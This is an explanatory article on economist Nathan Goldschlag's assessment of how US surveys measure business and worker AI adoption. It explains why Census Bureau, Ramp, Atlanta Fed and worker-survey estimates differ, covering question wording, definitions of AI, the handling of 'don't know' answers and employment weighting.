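# Nathan Goldschlag on measuring how widely AI is used in the US economy

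## Goldschlag's work and why two Census surveys give different figures

Nathan Goldschlag is an economist who studies how businesses take up new technology, in particular how many American firms and workers use artificial intelligence (AI). This number matters because AI can change jobs and output only where people use it. No register records AI use, so researchers survey firms or workers, or look at what firms buy. Their estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent.

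According to his curriculum vitae, Goldschlag joined the US Census Bureau as a business analyst in 2008, became an economist at its Center for Economic Studies in 2014 and was principal economist from 2022 to 2025. He then became Director of Research at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy research organization in Washington. His work at the Bureau included writing survey questions about technology, so he now assesses surveys he helped to design. He sets out his views on measuring AI use mainly in three texts. One is a post for EIG's newsletter about how many businesses use AI. Another is *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (2025), a chapter in a Census Bureau research report that he wrote with Emin Dinlersoz, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger. The most recent is *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report he wrote alone for EIG in June 2026, in which he warns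 researchers against relying on any single measure.

That advice applies even within the Census Bureau, which has two surveys of AI use that do not agree.

### The slow survey and the fast one

The Census Bureau runs the slower of the two surveys, the Annual Business Survey (ABS), with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation. It covers private nonfarm firms with at least one employee. The sample is about 300,000 firms in most years and about 850,000 in economic census years, and it always includes firms with more than 500 employees. Response is high. *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), by Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues including Goldschlag, reports a response rate of 68.7 percent for the technology questions in the 2019 round.

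The form is long, with a regular part on the firm's owners and research spending and rotating modules on other subjects. In the 2019 technology module, a firm could answer that it had not used AI, that it had tested AI without using it, that its use was low, moderate or high, or that it did not know. Users also answered questions about their motives and the number and skills of their workers, and every firm could say what stood in the way of adoption. A two-question survey could not produce findings this detailed. For instance, the U.S. Census Bureau reported in *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) that 45.8 percent of firms adopting AI wanted to improve the quality or reliability of their processes, and that 58 percent of users thought AI was only "somewhat important" to those processes.

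The Annual Business Survey's results come out late. The 2023 round covered 2020 to 2022, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics published the tables in *Annual Business Survey* (2024) on October 29, 2024. The center published the next round's tables, with data for 2023, in *Annual Business Survey* (2026) on August 17, 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the 2023 round, the latest in Goldschlag's June report, covers at most about a month in which firms could use ChatGPT. The Bureau also does not include AI questions in the survey every year.

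The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) grew out of the Small Business Pulse Survey, a quick survey run during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau recounted in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026). Its yearly sample of about 1.2 million firms is larger than that of the ABS, but the Bureau divides it into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm once every twelve weeks. The core form has about 26 questions, most of which ask only for a direction of change or a yes or no. Since September 2023, two of the questions have been about AI. In the original wording, one asked whether the firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the past two weeks, and the other asked whether it expected to do so within six months. From December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau added a temporary supplement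 of 13 more questions on topics such as the types of AI firms used and their reasons for not using it. The Bureau publishes results within two weeks of collection.

Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 to 30,000 answers in each two-week round. That is enough for a national figure, but more detailed breakdowns rest on few answers. The Bureau withholds any figure that might reveal information about an individual business, which is why about 28 percent of the state-level figures on AI use for 2023 to 2025 are missing. A low response rate can also bias the results in a way that a larger sample would not fix. The Bureau weights the answers to match the country's firms by state, sector and size, but the weights cannot correct the bias if firms interested in AI are more or less willing to reply than similar firms that are not.

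Dinlersoz and colleagues argue that the Bureau needs both surveys because of how technologies usually spread. The share of firms using a technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time. It stays nearly flat while a few pioneers experiment, rises steeply, then flattens again once most of the firms that will ever adopt the technology have done so. Occasional detailed surveys can show who the pioneers are, what else they have invested in and what holds other firms back. During the steep rise, though, results that take two years to appear are already out of date when they are published. A short survey every two weeks is better suited to this stage and more likely to catch the point at which adoption starts to climb, but it can only collect information that simple questions can elicit.

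The case for having both surveys depends little on adoption following an S-curve, because it would hold for any technology whose pace of adoption changes. Neither survey can show in advance where adoption will level off or which technologies are worth asking about. For example, the Bureau added a question about self-checkout lanes to its 2017 economic census because the lanes seemed certain to become universal in supermarkets, but some chains then removed them and Amazon's Go stores did without them.

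### From 3.2 to 5.4 percent

The early results from the two surveys look like this:

| Survey | What the question covered | Period | Share of firms | Share of workers at those firms | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ABS | Any of five AI-related technologies | 2017 | under 6% | 18% | left out |
| 2019 ABS | "Artificial intelligence" | 2016–2018 | 3.2% | 12.6% | left out |
| BTOS, September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | two weeks | 3.7% | about 4.5% | counted |
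| BTOS, February 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | two weeks | 5.4% | nearly 9% | counted |

AI use among firms did not drop by almost half and then take five years to return to its starting level, although the column for firms, taken at face value, suggests that it did.

The drop from just under 6 percent to 3.2 percent comes mostly from a change in the question. In 2018 the Bureau gave firms a list of advanced technologies, and researchers later classed five of them as AI-related: automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition. The form did not mention AI in connection with them. A firm with an old rule-based voice system could truthfully report voice recognition without owning anything an engineer would now call AI. The 2019 form named and defined artificial intelligence. Timing is a poor explanation for the drop,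 because the later survey's three-year window includes 2017 and a longer window gives a firm more chances to count as a user.

Timing does matter when comparing the ABS with the BTOS, because five years passed between them and large language models arrived. The surveys also ask about periods of different lengths. A firm that used AI for a few months in 2017 and then stopped belongs in the 2019 ABS figure, but the BTOS counts a firm only if it used AI within a particular two-week period. Stopping may not be rare. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), which Goldschlag co-authored, found that 14.5 percent of the firms then using AI did not expect to be using it in the following six months. If anything, the shorter period lowers the BTOS figure, so comparing the two surveys understates the growth in AI use.

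That leaves the firms that do not know whether they use AI. Researchers working with the 2018 and 2019 ABS left them out of the calculation, and those working with the BTOS kept them in:

- ABS studies: yes ÷ (yes + no)
- BTOS studies: yes ÷ (yes + no + don't know)

Suppose that 1,000 firms answer, of which 54 say they use AI, 846 say they don't and 100 don't know. The BTOS method divides 54 by all 1,000 firms, which gives 5.4 percent. The ABS method leaves out the firms that don't know and divides 54 by 900, which gives 6.0 percent from the same answers. The real share of firms that didn't know whether they used AI was also close to a tenth. In the tabulations by Bonney and colleagues, 8 percent of firms were unsure about both the present and the future, 2.5 percent were unsure about the present but did not expect to use AI later, and a fraction of a percent were unsure about the present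 but did expect to. The same calculation works for expected use, where 22.9 percent of firms did not know. The 6.6 percent of all firms that expected to use AI becomes 8.6 percent of those with an answer, which is the figure the paper gives.

In a footnote, Dinlersoz and colleagues date the 6.0 percent figure to September 2024, which is almost certainly a mistake. The figure comes from Bonney and colleagues, whose paper is dated March 2024 and who give it for the end of their sample period, February 2024. A reader who trusted the footnote would conclude that AI use had barely changed in the seven months after February.

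Both ways of handling the "don't know" answers rest on an assumption. Keeping them in the total treats every unsure firm as a non-user. Leaving them out assumes that unsure firms use AI at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful because they are bigger, with an average of 49 employees against 34 for users and 19 for non-users. Bonney and colleagues kept the answers in partly because a firm that plans to use AI may not know whether someone there already uses it. In testing, some respondents also worked in accounts and knew little about their firm's technology. In early 2024, about twice as many firms were unsure as said yes. If half of the unsure firms were using AI, the true rate would have been nearly double the published one.

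Once the methods match, the measured growth depends on which ABS round is the starting point. The 6.0 percent figure is close to double the 2019 figure of 3.2 percent, which is the comparison Bonney and colleagues make, but barely higher than the 2018 figure. Their comparison is the better one because the 2019 ABS and the BTOS both used the term "artificial intelligence" when asking firms, and the 2018 list did not.

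Goldschlag's June 2026 report also needs careful reading, because its chart of estimates includes ABS figures for two dates that define AI use differently. According to the chart's note, the 2019 figure covers firms with low, moderate or high use, so the 3.2 percent excludes firms that had only tested AI. The 2023 figure, which he gives as about 6 percent, covers firms "testing or using" AI. He does not separate the two groups, so part of the apparent rise may come from firms that were only trying AI out. Testing probably does not explain all of it, because 5 percent of firms in the 2022 round had used AI at least "a little" during 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, though that form offered yet another set of answers.

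### Counting workers instead of firms

The share of firms that use AI gives a corner shop the same weight as a carmaker. The employment-weighted use rate is instead the share of all workers who are employed at firms that report using AI. In the 2019 ABS, Acemoglu and colleagues found that 3.2 percent of firms used AI and that those firms employed 12.6 percent of workers. A similar gap would arise if, out of 100 firms, the three that used AI had 50 employees each and the other 97 had ten each. Those three firms would employ about 13 percent of workers.

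The 12.6 percent figure counts every employee of a firm that uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves. A warehouse with 5,000 staff and one forecasting program adds all 5,000 to the total. Dividing 12.6 by 3.2, the percentage of firms using AI, gives about four, so the average AI-using firm in the 2019 ABS had roughly four times as many employees as the average firm. The same division for the BTOS in February 2024 gives less than two, which suggests that the firms reporting AI use in that survey were much closer to average size.

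The breakdowns by firm size support the same conclusion. In the ABS, AI use rises with firm size. In the 2019 round, fewer than 3 percent of firms below the median size for their industry used AI, compared with more than 5 percent of the largest 1 percent of firms. For 2021, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reported a much steeper increase, from 4 percent of firms with one to four employees to about 45 percent of those with 10,000 or more. In the early BTOS, the relationship is U-shaped. Bonney and colleagues found that 5.5 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, with lower rates among those with five to 99, 4.8 percent among those with 100 to 249, and 7.2 percent among those with 250 or more.

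They explain this by a change in AI itself. Earlier systems needed large stores of data and money for integration, which favored big firms, while a chatbot costs little and suits a business where two people do every job. This is plausible but not established. The studies used different size classes, and the BTOS figures for big firms are probably too low because firms that answer "don't know" tend to be large and are counted as non-users. That undercount would flatten the right-hand side of the U, but it would not produce the higher use among small firms on the left. Bonney and colleagues still found heavier use among small firms than in the ABS after removing the "don't know" answers.

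The U-shaped pattern may not have lasted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the overall rate of AI use was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, and that firms with 20 or more employees had the highest rates. By then, however, the Bureau had broadened its question to cover AI in any business function.

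## How the wording of the question changes the figure

In November 2025 the Census Bureau reworded the BTOS question about AI, and the use rate rose from 10 percent of firms in September to 17.3 percent. For two years the question had covered only AI that a firm used "in producing goods or services". The new question covers AI used "in any of its business functions". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) printed both wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. They otherwise match, since both cover two weeks and give machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI.

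The production question left out much of what firms do with AI. In his newsletter post, Goldschlag gives the examples of writing marketing material, organizing accounting or tax information, and brainstorming ideas for new products. The U.S. Census Bureau gives drafting emails as another example. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for advertising should have answered no in September and yes in November, although nothing at the firm had changed.

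Some of the increase, though probably a small part, was real growth, because two months passed between the surveys and a government shutdown left a gap in the data. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the rate under the production question had risen by 3.9 percentage points over the year before the revision. At that pace, two months would add about 0.7 points, so the change in wording would account for more than six of the 7.3 points. For comparison, the rate under the old question took about 20 months to rise from 4.6 to 10 percent.

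Goldschlag also compares the two rates by sector and finds that the gap can be large and varies by industry, probably because industries sell different things. A software company that writes code with AI is using it in production, so it was already counted under the old question, while a builder who uses AI only for bids and invoices is counted only under the new one. The sector gaps are imprecise. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the sector rates at 1 to 3 points, which implies a margin of error of roughly 3 to 8 points on the difference between two surveys. In the noisiest sectors, a gap as large as the national one could be due to chance. Even under the broader question, more than six in ten businesses in the information sector, the heaviest user, reported no AI use.

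Because of these differences, the two series cannot be joined. Multiplying the older figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, would assume that broad use always exceeds narrow use in the same proportion. Among firms with 250 or more employees, Willison found that the rate rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026, a factor of 2.5. The rate for all firms rose by a factor of only about 1.8 over the same months. Large firms may have taken up AI faster that winter, but they also have more departments in which someone might be using it. The ratio was probably different in 2023 too, when fewer office workers had tried a chatbot.

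Goldschlag's June 2026 report charts the question about using AI in production separately from the one about using it in any business function. The 9 percent at the bottom of his range of estimates for 2025 is the production question's average for that year, and the any-function figure is nearly twice as high. The old figures were too low only as a measure of AI use in any function, though Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) called them an undercount.

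### What counts as AI

Neither wording makes clear what a firm should count as AI. Goldschlag lists this problem first among the difficulties of measurement in his June report. Respondents may not understand a highly technical definition, while a vague one leaves them to decide for themselves what qualifies, so the survey counts too many firms or too few.

The definitions he collects in the report's appendix show how much official surveys have differed. In the 2019 and 2023 ABS, the Bureau defined AI as "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent". That describes a field of study, so a shop owner may struggle to say whether the shop uses AI. A longer definition on the same forms helps by giving examples, such as website recommendations and sales forecasting.

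For the 2023–24 AI supplement, the Bureau described AI as computer systems and software that can do "tasks normally requiring human intelligence". This is easier to understand, but the examples that follow include predictive analytics and data analytics. Taken literally, data analytics covers a lot of ordinary spreadsheet work.

The 2025–26 supplement defines generative AI separately as AI that uses prompts or other inputs to create text, images, music, videos or code. It names products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Respondents will recognize those names more easily than a phrase like "natural language processing", but the list will become outdated as products change. A retailer that forecasts demand with machine learning and uses no chatbot would count as an AI user under the ABS definition and the 2023–24 definition, but would answer no to the question on generative AI.

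The Census Bureau's 2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which covers about 30,000 manufacturing plants, gives a cleaner test of how much the definition of AI matters. It asked first about specific uses, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and then about specific technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. Dinlersoz and colleagues report that 23 percent of plants used some form of AI, but only 13 percent did under a narrower definition similar to that of the ABS. Both figures come from the same plants' answers to the same survey, so neither growth in AI use nor a change in respondents can explain the difference.

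Even the 13 percent is well above the figure from the 2019 ABS, which found that fewer than 5 percent of manufacturing firms used AI. Part of the gap comes from the later date and from counting plants instead of firms, since a large company may own many plants. The prompts probably mattered too, because they remind people of systems they would not otherwise think of as AI.

The Census factory survey also treats predictive analytics, meaning statistical forecasting, as related to AI but distinct from it. Among the plants surveyed, 65 percent used predictive analytics, nearly three times the share that used AI. The 2023–24 supplement defines predictive analytics as a type of AI, so a manufacturer that followed its definition could report using AI when it used only predictive analytics.

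### Unnoticed use and casual use

A better definition would still miss AI that respondents don't know they have. Goldschlag points out that specialized software may contain machine learning without the user knowing, so surveys understate how far AI has spread. Dinlersoz and colleagues cite an email program that suggests replies. Firms may report such incidental use as "no" or "don't know". It is not obvious that the Bureau should try to count all such use, though. If suggested email replies counted, almost every business with an email account might qualify as an AI user, and the use rate would be little help in identifying which firms had changed how they work.

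The opposite problem is that a "yes" covers very different amounts of use. Goldschlag distinguishes formal use, where a firm builds AI into its production process, from informal use, where workers use it as they choose, and notes that the share of tasks done with AI varies widely in both. A firm where one person asked a chatbot to polish an advertisement last week gives the same answer as one that runs its customer service on AI. The any-function question makes this problem worse because much of the extra use it picks up is likely to be light office use.

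The 2025–26 supplement partly separates the two. In it, the Bureau asked firms about each of 15 business functions. It also asked whether employees used AI to help with work tasks such as writing emails or summarizing documents, and how many tasks AI had taken over from employees. These answers give more detail than a single yes or no, but the Bureau does not collect them every two weeks.

Goldschlag also points out that what people mean by AI changes as the technology does. A company that used an old machine-learning system to forecast sales might have called it AI in 2019. By 2026 its manager may think of AI as chatbots and answer no when asked whether the company uses AI, even though it still runs the same system. A survey question may therefore measure something different over time even if its wording stays the same. The examples in the main BTOS question did not mention generative AI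 until October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, and the same revision also replaced the word "AI".

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House described the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

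The Census Bureau changed the BTOS well before that deadline. In collections from October 19, the any-function question refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Its examples are now uses rather than named technologies, including generative SI for marketing, product design or coding, virtual SI agents for customer service, and SI-powered forecasting or pricing.

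The health care consultancy Kent Applied copies the Bureau's results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In its figures, the rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey under the old wording, 24.2 percent in the first under the new wording, and 25.0 percent in the next. The 0.4-point dip is well within the usual variation. The rate fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February 2026, when the question did not change.

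Neighboring surveys are not the best comparison, because they go to different panels of firms. It is better to set each result beside the one from twelve weeks earlier, when the Bureau last contacted the same panel:

| Two weeks ending | Term used | Use rate | Rate twelve weeks earlier | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 20, 2026 | AI | 23.8% | 21.7% | 2.1 |
| October 4, 2026 | AI | 24.6% | 21.5% | 3.1 |
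| October 18, 2026 | SI | 24.2% | 21.8% | 2.4 |
| November 1, 2026 | SI | 25.0% | 22.4% | 2.6 |

Over the last six surveys under the old wording, the twelve-week rise ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 points and averaged 2.5. The first two results under the new wording fit that pattern almost exactly. The panels are an imperfect control because only some of the firms in each panel reply, and not always the same ones. Still, a shift close to the size of the one in November 2025 would be obvious, and there is none.

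The new wording may still affect how firms answer. Some managers may be reluctant to say that their business uses "super intelligence", which would lower the rate. Others may see marketing or coding among the examples and realize that their own use counts, which would raise it. Because the Bureau changed the name and the examples together, the two effects could be cancelling out, and they cannot be separated using the national figure. The November 2025 change was easier to interpret because only the range of uses changed. Confusion about the name would be easier to detect in the share of firms answering "don't know", since a puzzled respondent may choose that answer instead of "no".

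The results by sector are too noisy to show much about the effect of the wording. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent when the wording changed, but it had also fallen by three points in early February, when the question had not changed.

### Keeping a series while updating the question

In his June report, published before the October change, Goldschlag says that definitions and questions may need periodic updating to keep up with what the technology can do. Dinlersoz and colleagues likewise warn that a survey can lock the Bureau into "obsolete concepts". The new examples help keep the question up to date, but the new name does not, because it came from an executive order and not from any change in the technology or in how firms talk about it.

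Each update makes growth harder to measure because it creates a break in the data. Goldschlag recommends that the ABS keep a consistent core of questions and add supplements that change as needs do, with the BTOS as the model. This division is sensible, but the Bureau made both recent changes to the core of the BTOS, and more may follow. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of an official notice, the Bureau plans to move questions about generative AI and employment from the supplement into the core. Only firms that report using AI would see these questions, so any break in the data from the main question would also affect the data from these.

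The Bureau could have solved much of the problem in November 2025 by sending the old question to a random half of one panel and the new question to the other half. With 20,000 to 30,000 replies in total, the margin of error on the difference would have been about one percentage point, or somewhat more after weighting, so one survey would have been enough to measure a gap of six or seven points. But every state and sector figure for those two weeks would have been based on half as many answers, which would have made the figures noisier and forced the Bureau to withhold more of them.

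A cheaper method would be to ask every firm the any-function question and then ask those that say yes whether they used AI to produce goods or services. This could continue both series by adding one short question, although people may answer the narrow question differently after hearing the broad one. The 2025–26 supplement already allows a rough version of this, because two of its 15 functions are producing goods and providing services. But it covers six months instead of two weeks, so its answers cannot be converted directly into the old rate.

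An overlap also measures the gap only for the period when both questions are asked. A comparison from late 2025 could not show how firms would have answered the any-function question in 2023, and it would not correct for the gradual change in what respondents mean by AI. To separate the effects of the new name and the new examples introduced in October, the Bureau would need four versions of the question, pairing each name with each set of examples. The executive order seems to rule out the two versions that use the old name, but the Bureau could still test the old examples against the new ones under the new name.

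## Why company records, executives and workers give higher figures

The new wording raised the official use rate to about 18 percent at the end of 2025, but most other estimates are far higher. In Goldschlag's June report, estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 percent in the BTOS, under its old question, to 78 percent in a survey of executives. An estimate from a company that can see what its customers buy falls between the two. Surveys of workers, which he discusses separately, range from about 20 to 55 percent. Much of the spread, but not all, arises because these sources count different things.

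### What companies pay for

Ramp provides software for managing business expenses, so it has records of its customers' spending. Its AI Index is the share of those customers that pay for AI models, platforms or tools. The index rose from 6.6 percent at the start of 2023 to 26 percent in January 2025 and 48 percent in February 2026.

Goldschlag considers purchases perhaps the most direct measure of whether a firm uses AI. Payment records don't require anyone to interpret a definition or know what colleagues in another department are doing. But they miss free tools, and Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini free with their office software. They also don't show how much anyone uses a paid subscription.

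Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argued for nearly a year that the Census Bureau's figure was too low. He thought the phrase "goods or services" in the survey question would confuse respondents, especially at software companies, and that it left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. The Bureau's own test interviews, which he quotes, support his view. Some respondents thought the question did not apply because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

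Kharazian was right about the question, but the new wording closed only about a fifth of the gap. Ramp's index for December 2025 was 46.6 percent, about 37 points above the last rate under the old question and 29 points above the rate under the new one. The phrase "goods or services" cannot explain the remaining 29 points, because the Bureau has dropped it. The difference between buying AI and using it is not a good explanation either. A firm that uses only a free chatbot counts as a user in the BTOS but not in Ramp's index, so if both covered the same firms, Ramp's figure should be lower. It could still be higher if many BTOS respondents didn't know what their firm was paying for.

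A more likely explanation is that Ramp's customers are unusual. Goldschlag objects that they do not represent American businesses as a whole, and that the index cannot show the national trend without reweighting, which means counting each kind of firm in proportion to its share of all businesses. Suppose 60 percent of Ramp's customers were technology firms, and 70 percent of those firms paid for AI, compared with 15 percent of the other customers. The index would be 48 percent. If technology firms made up 5 percent of businesses nationally, the reweighted figure would be about 18 percent. This example is invented, but it shows that the mix of customers alone could produce a gap as large as the real one.

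Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that Ramp records, such as industry and size. A restaurant that buys expense software may be keener on new technology than one that doesn't, and adjusting for industry would not remove that difference.

The objection is stronger for the level of AI use than for its growth. The official rate more than doubled between September 2023 and September 2025, although Kharazian wrote that it "refused to budge". In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) calculates that it grew by 68 percent in the second of those years. Ramp's index grew at a similar pace, by 79 percent between January and December 2025. The two differ more over shorter periods. Ramp's index jumped 13 points in the few months after January 2025, but Allen finds that growth in the BTOS slowed in the second quarter.

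Goldschlag also worries about how long such figures will last, because a company can stop publishing them whenever they no longer suit its business.

### What executives report

The 78 percent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In November 2025 the bank asked them which of seven kinds of AI technology their business currently used, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other", and received 1,032 responses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, report a US use rate of 78 percent for at least one kind and 54 percent for generating text with large language models.

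They argue that executives should be asked because they have the clearest view of their own firms and good reason to be well informed. A Census form, by contrast, may end up with a junior employee who knows little about the firm's technology. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone, checks who they are and does not pay them. This matters because impostors can make up as much as 80 percent of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups.

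Goldschlag doubts that this explains much of the gap. He cites *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the Census Bureau's analysis of its second AI supplement, which he did not co-write. The paper compares BTOS respondents in different jobs, from owners and top executives to administrative staff. Goldschlag reads the results as suggesting that who fills in the form could make only a modest difference to the overall use rate. He adds that leaders are more likely to answer at smaller firms, so the BTOS should be most accurate there. Yet the use rate at small firms was about 18 percent in early 2026, against the 78 percent that Yotzov and colleagues report. He also points out that the Bureau tests new questions on the kind of people who will answer them, and rewrites or drops any questions they cannot answer.

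The comparison of 78 with 18 is flawed because 78 percent is the share of workers whose firms use AI, not the share of firms that use it. Yotzov and colleagues write of "78% of firms", but they state in the note to their chart that the US results are employment-weighted. Allen also describes the figure as a share of workers, and John Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the 2026 Census paper, made the same point in an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). Goldschlag's chart nevertheless presents the figure, which is the top of his range, as a share of businesses.

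Bonney and colleagues give the corresponding BTOS figure in their 2026 paper. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the 18 percent of firms that used AI in a business function employed 32 percent of workers. Comparing 78 percent with 32 percent instead of 18 percent reduces the gap from 60 percentage points to 46.

Neither number suits Goldschlag's point about small firms, however. Allen gives the executive survey's unweighted rate as 69.4 percent, but that is not a national share of firms either, because firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27 percent of the responses and make up only 0.9 percent of US firms. A rough estimate for smaller firms is possible if we assume that all firms below 250 employees had one use rate, all larger firms had another, and the survey weighted the two groups by their shares of national employment. Rates of about 61 percent for the smaller firms and 91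 percent for the larger ones would then produce both the unweighted 69.4 percent and the weighted 78 percent.

On that estimate, Goldschlag should have compared 18 percent with about 61 percent. His argument still holds, because a 43-point gap is too big to be explained by junior staff filling in the form at firms where the owner often does it. "Don't know" answers can't explain the gap either. They made up 10 to 11 percent of BTOS responses in late 2025, so even if every unsure firm used AI, the overall rate would have been only about 29 percent.

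His argument is weaker for large firms. Their leaders are less likely to answer the BTOS, and firms with 250 or more employees employ 56 percent of all workers, so mistakes on their forms have a large effect on the employment-weighted rate. The Bureau's testing does not prevent all mistakes, since some respondents in the interviews Kharazian quotes thought that a question already in the survey did not apply to their business.

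Haltiwanger thinks differences in the mix of firms largely explain the gap between the two surveys. He says the BTOS gives very similar numbers, with use rates of 50 to 70 percent, for firms with a similar mix of sizes and industries. But the published employment-weighted rates of 60 to 70 percent are for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The Atlanta Fed's survey aims to cover the whole economy, and 38 percent of its responses came from firms with fewer than 50 employees. Even the highest rates in the BTOS are below the Atlanta Fed survey's average of 78 percent.

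The list of technologies may also have helped executives remember uses of AI, as the prompts in the Census factory survey probably did, and it includes some technologies, such as robotics, that many people wouldn't call AI. But the list cannot explain the whole gap, because the 54 percent for text generation alone is well above the 32 percent for any AI in the BTOS. Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and that firms in the BTOS may still think only of substantial uses.

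### What workers report

Workers can describe their own use without knowing anything about company policy. The surveys below ask them about it in different ways:

| Survey | Period | Question | Any use | Used last week | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Do you use generative AI for your job? | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Gallup | January–March 2026 | How often do you use AI in your role? | 50% | not asked | 13% |
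| Census Bureau household survey | March 2026 | Have you used AI at work for any of 11 tasks? | 55% | about 39% | about 13% |
| Pew Research Center | 2025 | How much of your work is done with AI? | 21% | not asked | not asked |

The Real-Time Population Survey is a national online survey by academic and Federal Reserve economists, with 5,000 to 6,000 responses to its questions on generative AI. Haltiwanger put its figure at about 43 percent in his interview, recorded in August 2026. Since August 2025 the survey has also shown workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they do and which they use generative AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

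Gallup's 50 percent, which The Common Sense reported in *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), includes anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year. The share using it at least a few times a week was 28 percent. Goldschlag's report gives Gallup's 2025 figure as 19 percent, which probably counts only frequent users, since 46 percent of workers reported at least occasional use in the last quarter of that year.

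Pew's question is even stricter. Workers could answer "all", "most", "some", "not much" or "none", and Pew asked only those who had heard of AI use in the workplace. Someone who asks a chatbot for help once a month could reasonably answer "not much", and the 21 percent probably leaves such people out.

The highest figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau itself. In *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), published in August, the Bureau reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI at work for at least one of the listed tasks. The most common task was searching for information or technical help, at 37 percent. But 30 percent of these users had not used AI in the past week, so only about 39 percent of all workers had. About 13 percent of all workers, or 24 percent of the users, had used it every day.

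The three surveys that measure daily use all put it at 12 or 13 percent, even though they cover slightly different months and only the Real-Time Population Survey restricts its question to generative AI. Their figures for any use differ by as much as 14 points, mainly because they count occasional users differently.

Goldschlag values researchers' surveys for their speed and flexibility, but notes that their samples are small and their questions less thoroughly tested than the government's. He wants the government to add AI questions to the monthly Current Population Survey. The Bureau's August figure, published after his report, came from a different federal household survey and shows that such a survey can collect this information.

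### How the figures fit together

The share of firms using AI can be low while the employment-weighted share is high and the share of workers using it falls in between. For example, an economy of ten firms and 100 workers might have one firm with 55 workers and nine with five each. Suppose the large firm and one small firm use AI, and 30 workers at the large firm and all five at the small one use it themselves. Then 20% of firms use AI, those firms employ 60% of workers, and 35% of workers use it themselves.

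- Share of firms using AI: 2 ÷ 10 = 20 percent
- Employment-weighted share: (55 + 5) ÷ 100 = 60 percent
- Share of workers using AI: (30 + 5) ÷ 100 = 35 percent

Now suppose the person who fills in the large firm's form doesn't know about the AI and answers no. The measured share of firms drops to 10 percent and the employment-weighted share to 5 percent, while the share of workers stays at 35 percent.

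This second case matters because the share of workers using AI cannot exceed the employment-weighted share if every firm reports its workers' use, yet in the survey figures it does. The BTOS found that 32 percent of workers were at AI-using firms over the winter of 2025–26, but 35 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI in a single week in November. In the Bureau's household survey, the figure for March was about 39 percent. Even a gap this small is important, because the shares could match only if everyone at the AI-using firms used AI.

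Surveys of workers also include people the BTOS does not cover, such as government employees, but there are probably too few of them to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that many respondents answer no even though some of their firm's staff use AI, either because they do not know about it or because they do not count it as use by the firm. The BTOS therefore probably understates the employment-weighted share. The executive survey may well overstate it, and Allen treats its 78 percent as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work.

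### Matching the question to the people who can answer it

Goldschlag's general rule is that the choice between surveying firms and surveying workers must fit the question. A worker can report using a chatbot last week but usually does not know why the firm hired one person or laid off another. Managers are better placed to explain those decisions but may not know which of their staff use chatbots. Neither kind of survey can replace the other, and a difference between their results does not by itself mean that one is wrong.

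The 2025–26 supplement applies part of this rule with separate questions on business functions and workers' tasks. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of those the Bureau contacted. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in no more than three functions. The most common functions among all AI-using firms were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Production and distribution were among the least common, which helps explain why the old production question missed so much AI use.

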